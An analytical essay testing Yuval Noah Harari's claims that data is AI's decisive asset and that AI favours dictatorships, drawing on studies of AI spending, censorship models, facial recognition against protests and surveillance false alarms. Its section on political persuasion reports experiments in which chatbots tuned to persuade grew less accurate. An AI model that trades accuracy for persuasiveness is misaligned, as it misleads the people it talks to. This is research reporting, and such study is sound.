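Still, it gives a rough idea of how to judge Harari's comparison between a database on a billion people and partial records on a million. If medical or personal records behaved like text, a thousand times more data would shrink the error caused by limited data by about 92%. That is a huge advantage, so diminishing returns do not refute him there. They matter more between rivals who both have hundreds of millions of records, because doubling their data would remove less than a quarter of the small amount of this error that remained.

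### A chess champion without human games

The most impressive example of AI in Harari's Atlantic essay fits badly with his claim that data is the most important asset, because it needed no human data. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games or strategies. Harari marvelled that after four hours of learning it could beat Stockfish 8, a former computer champion, in 28 games out of 100 without losing any. He used this to argue that machines could be creative and might make human workers irrelevant, but he did not discuss how it fits with his claim about data.

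AlphaZero learned chess from data it generated itself. David Silver and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2017 that it played about 44 million games against itself in training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. Owning records of centuries of human games therefore gave no one an advantage over someone with enough machines.

Chess is an unusually easy case, because a computer can play a whole game by itself and determine with certainty who won. Mathematics and programming have some of this advantage, since a program can often check an answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trying problems and receiving a reward for correct solutions, with no human solutions to imitate at that stage. But it started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people. Hacking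 humans still requires data about them, because nobody can simulate the teenager in Harari's Davos example well enough to learn what he feels without measuring him.

### What AI developers pay for

AI developers spend far more on machines than on data, which suggests that data is not the scarcest input to AI. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $91 billion in 2025 and Meta's was about $72 billion, most of it on servers, data centres and network equipment. Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion for the year and Meta forecast $115–135 billion.

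Data licences cost little by comparison. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times a reported $20–25 million a year to use its journalism in AI. That is about two cents for every $100 of Amazon's capital expenditure that year. The total was around $130 billion, though this included warehouses as well as data centres.

The biggest payment for data so far was a legal settlement. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Two months later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, twenty times the settlement. The $3,000 overstates what a book was worth as training data, because Anthropic was paying for the piracy. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and Anthropic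 could have bought most of the books at the ordinary price.

It is fairer to compare spending within one developer and to include data made to order. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and simulated tasks to train its models, and $8 billion a year by 2030. Computing still costs several times more, but spending on data is substantial and growing.

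Spending is also an imperfect measure of scarcity, because developers took most of their text from the web without paying, and companies like Google and Meta collect data from their own users. But Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. After that, developers would depend more on data they generate themselves or that others control.

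Some kinds of data are already hard to get. Hospitals hold medical records that developers can't simply download. An expert needs hours to write a difficult legal or scientific task with a reliable way of marking the answer. User feedback is harder still to buy, because a company needs users first. The programming tool Cursor trains its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions, which a rival with the same chips but no customers could not do. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version of the model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

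Harari has a reasonable case for particular kinds of data, including the intimate records that worried him most, but a much weaker one for data in general, since the typical web page is neither scarce nor expensive.

### Voting on where to put the machines

The machines that process data also need land, and many Americans do not want them nearby. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

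These votes show that the need for land and machines can still delay companies that have all the data they want. A data centre, unlike the data itself, has to be in a particular town and connected to the grid, and residents may get to vote on it. The votes do not prove that people care more about land than about data, because towns can vote on building sites but do not hold referendums on databases.

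## Does control of data favour dictatorships?

Harari's political claim could be right even if data were worth little money, because a ruler can use data to govern or to stay in power without selling it. In the Atlantic essay, Harari argued that 20th-century dictatorships fell behind because no central office could process all the information fast enough to make good decisions. He thinks AI removes that limit, and that one database on a billion people will produce better algorithms than partial records on a million. He therefore argues that centralised systems may come to outperform distributed ones.

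Better algorithms do not guarantee better government. A complete set of medical records helps researchers find the genes behind a disease, but it won't help a minister decide whether to build a railway. The numbers in the example also somewhat overstate the disadvantage of democracies. Facebook, an American company, has more users than China has people, and each doubling of the data helps less than the one before.

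"Outperform" could mean that dictatorships become more efficient, making better decisions and growing richer, or that they become better at repression. These need separate evidence, because a government can repress its people very effectively and still keep them poor, as North Korea's has.

### Lange's computer

Economists were arguing about central planning long before machine learning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born critic of socialism, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to sail half-empty, but the ship would be gone by the time a statistician had recorded this. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone gathering it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers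 use less of it, even if they don't know why the price rose.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He thought of the market as a pre-electronic computing device. Harari's argument is close to Lange's, with machine learning in place of the equations.

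A follower of Hayek can reply that a faster computer does the calculation but doesn't collect the knowledge. Some knowledge is local, like the shipper's, and some is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't put it into words. People also misreport what they know. Technology has weakened parts of this reply, since sensors now report a ship's load automatically, and a model can learn the sound of a failing engine from recordings without a mechanic explaining it.

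Lying is harder to fix with technology. In a dictatorship, an official who reports bad results may lose his job, and nobody outside the hierarchy is free to contradict him. In *Juking the Stats*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace found that Chinese provinces' reported economic growth exceeded their growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years when provincial leaders changed. This suggests that officials inflated the figures when their careers were at stake.

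But the electricity figures exposed them, which supports Harari's case. A ruler with many independent measurements can catch subordinates who lie about anything a meter or satellite can check. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with disloyal subordinates among the advantages AI gives autocrats. Harari made a similar point at Davos in 2020, when he warned that surveillance regimes would watch people more closely the higher they rose. Meters are much less useful for finding out what the public thinks.

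### What frightened people post

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could leave autocrats even more ignorant of public opinion. Machine learning picks up biases from its data under any government. In a democracy, people who notice that a hiring algorithm rejects their group can protest and seek redress. Few people in a dictatorship dare to point out such errors, so the errors feed back into the system and confirm the leader's beliefs. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell said he had written the 2022 article out of vexation with Harari's essay, and admitted that the article's arguments were only "plausibility claims".

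Eddie Yang, another political scientist, independently developed a similar argument and tested it. He scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate an AI censor became. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the model has few examples of dissent to learn from and fails to recognise it later. Governments most need their censors in crises, when the loss of accuracy was larger, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

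Giving the model more of the same data barely helped. Adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects did help, because they contained the kind of language that people avoid on Weibo. An autocracy can therefore make up for some of its bad data by borrowing from freer countries. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, doubts that borrowing helps very much, since the puns and code words people use on Chinese platforms often don't appear on Western ones. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, pointed out that data also flows the other way, and censored text can influence AI built in democracies.

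Yang measured how well a machine censors, which is a task of repression, so his results are only indirect evidence about how well autocrats run an economy. They also don't address Harari's best example, genetic data. Fear can make people hide their opinions but can't change their DNA, so in genetics and medical research, a state that collects everything might well get the advantage Harari predicted.

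An earlier experiment, Yang and Roberts's *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), shows why the size of a dataset can mislead. It compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publishing it. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a word embedding, so that words that often occur together end up close to each other. They could then measure, for instance, whether "democracy" was closer to "stability" or to "chaos".

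The two encyclopedias produced significantly different associations for democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. Models trained on the same headlines, but with different embeddings, also differed in whether they classified headlines on these subjects as positive or negative. One encyclopedia had no page on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, even though it was much larger than the other. A government may be happy with a chatbot that is biased against democracy, but the same bias is a problem if officials use the model to find out what citizens want.

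Rulers have other ways of finding out what the public thinks. Farrell mentioned opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China leaves the internet open enough for the central government to monitor public complaints, but prevents people from using it to organise.

Even good information may not produce good decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer in the short term but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and becomes more likely to pick the wrong policy. More data would not fix this, because the people in such a regime who know better cannot stop him.

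### Cameras against protesters

The evidence on repression is more favourable to Harari. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. The researchers got around the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They estimated how favourable each place's weather was to unrest, then checked whether favourable weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In their basic version, the result was roughly:

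Effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

S is the stock of AI that the local police had bought, in standard deviations above the average (one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Weather and unrest are also measured in standard deviations. The effect of the weather on unrest is 0.92 in a place with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in a place one standard deviation above average. For AI and high-resolution cameras together, an increase of one standard deviation cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made no significant difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local government.

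The estimate of 0.23 is imprecise and only borderline significant, though it gets firmer once the researchers allow for population. Police departments also did not buy their AI at random, and Beraja and colleagues warned against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Still, the study is much better evidence than an anecdote about cameras, and it suggests that facial recognition helps police prevent protests.

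The study also offers some support for the claim about efficiency. Firms that won police contracts in places with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. One possible reason is that the firms could reuse what they had learned from government data. But the contracts also brought in money, and the number of products is a poor measure of their quality.

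The best-known evidence on the survival of whole regimes comes from *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. They reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average. This correlation may partly reflect the fact that secure, wealthy regimes can more easily afford the technology. Digital repression also includes shutting down the internet, which doesn't require data about anyone. *The Digital Dictators* also found that dictatorships that increased digital repression tended to torture and kill more opponents, so the technology did not simply replace violence.

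It is still unclear whether AI makes repression cheaper overall. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI. But Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reported that Chinese platforms still need people to judge ambiguous posts. He cited a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

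### Ten thousand false alarms

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they are looking for. Finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary people is much harder, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, showed with a simple example. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else:

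0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in a thousand of the people the system flags is a real threat. If the police make it less sensitive, they get fewer false alarms but miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they think no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise only about ten false alarms. But developers would need many examples of dissidents to train such a system, and dissidents are rare and try to hide.

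A dictator may not care what happens to 10,000 innocent people, but they and their families do. During the pandemic, Chinese officials used phone apps that coded people green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The system quarantined people by mistake, often with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Public anger grew, and that November people in several cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. The government lifted most of the restrictions in December, but it also detained some of the protesters.

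Harari's essay presents the arrest of a Palestinian labourer as a preview of total surveillance. In October 2017, the man posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they realised the mistake. The case is a poor example of hacking a human being, since the software mistranslated a greeting, but it shows that faulty software can still lead to an arrest.

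### What could a bracelet detect?

Harari's biometric bracelet is supposed to detect what people feel whatever they say, such as the anger of a North Korean who claps and smiles during the leader's speech. Gleiser doubted that anyone could map a brain so completely, since every instrument has limited precision. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan attacked Harari's science more broadly in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Current Affairs. She argued that he sacrifices science to sensationalism and bases his predictions on a view of biology that gives genes too much importance.

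Narayanan's point about genes is a problem for Harari's prediction that elites will redesign the species. But a secret police force only has to tell anger from other feelings, which doesn't require redesigning anyone or having Gleiser's complete map of the brain.

Even identifying anger from bodily signals is difficult. Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of how heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and similar measures change with emotion, and found no consistent bodily pattern that distinguished one emotion from another. If a man's pulse rises when he hears the leader's voice, he may be furious or afraid, and being monitored by the bracelet gives him good reason to be afraid. The police could compare him with his own past readings, but they would first need to know which of those were taken when he was angry.

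Gleiser conceded that governments can do a lot of damage without such fantastic detail, and he considered this the more realistic danger.

### Does propaganda need personal data?

Harari's idea of hacking humans includes manipulating them. If he is right, a persuader who knows a lot about someone should do much better than one who doesn't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested this in experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared them with people who had no such chat.

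Tailoring the messages to personal data made them less than half a percentage point more persuasive on average. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The most effective models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

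These results don't rule out Harari's fear. The models had only modest information about each person, and a state with medical histories or ten years of private messages might do better. But on this evidence, a propagandist would gain more from a better model than from more data about each citizen.

Persuasion can still work without such a file. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes a separate experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. A dictator could try to use this by deciding which chatbots people can use, and for that he needs control of the models and the network more than personal data.

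### Fear without mind-reading

Surveillance can also intimidate people without reading or changing their minds. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time, so all of them had to behave as if he were watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments get the same effect with a "panopticon bluff", in which they exaggerate what AI can do. Citizens who believe that AI can see everything they do censor themselves, so the state doesn't have to censor them.

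In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a man who joked about this to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The joke disappeared from his phone, and his colleague never received it. A simple filter for forbidden phrases could have done this without knowing anything about his character or feelings. But he now knew his private messages were being checked, and he might hesitate before joking again.

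This kind of fear leads people to pretend to be loyal. That produces the misleading data Yang studied, so the government knows less about how angry people are. The bluff can also fail when people see the system make mistakes or find that they can defy it.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979, and the cameras did not stop them. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may exceed thirty thousand.
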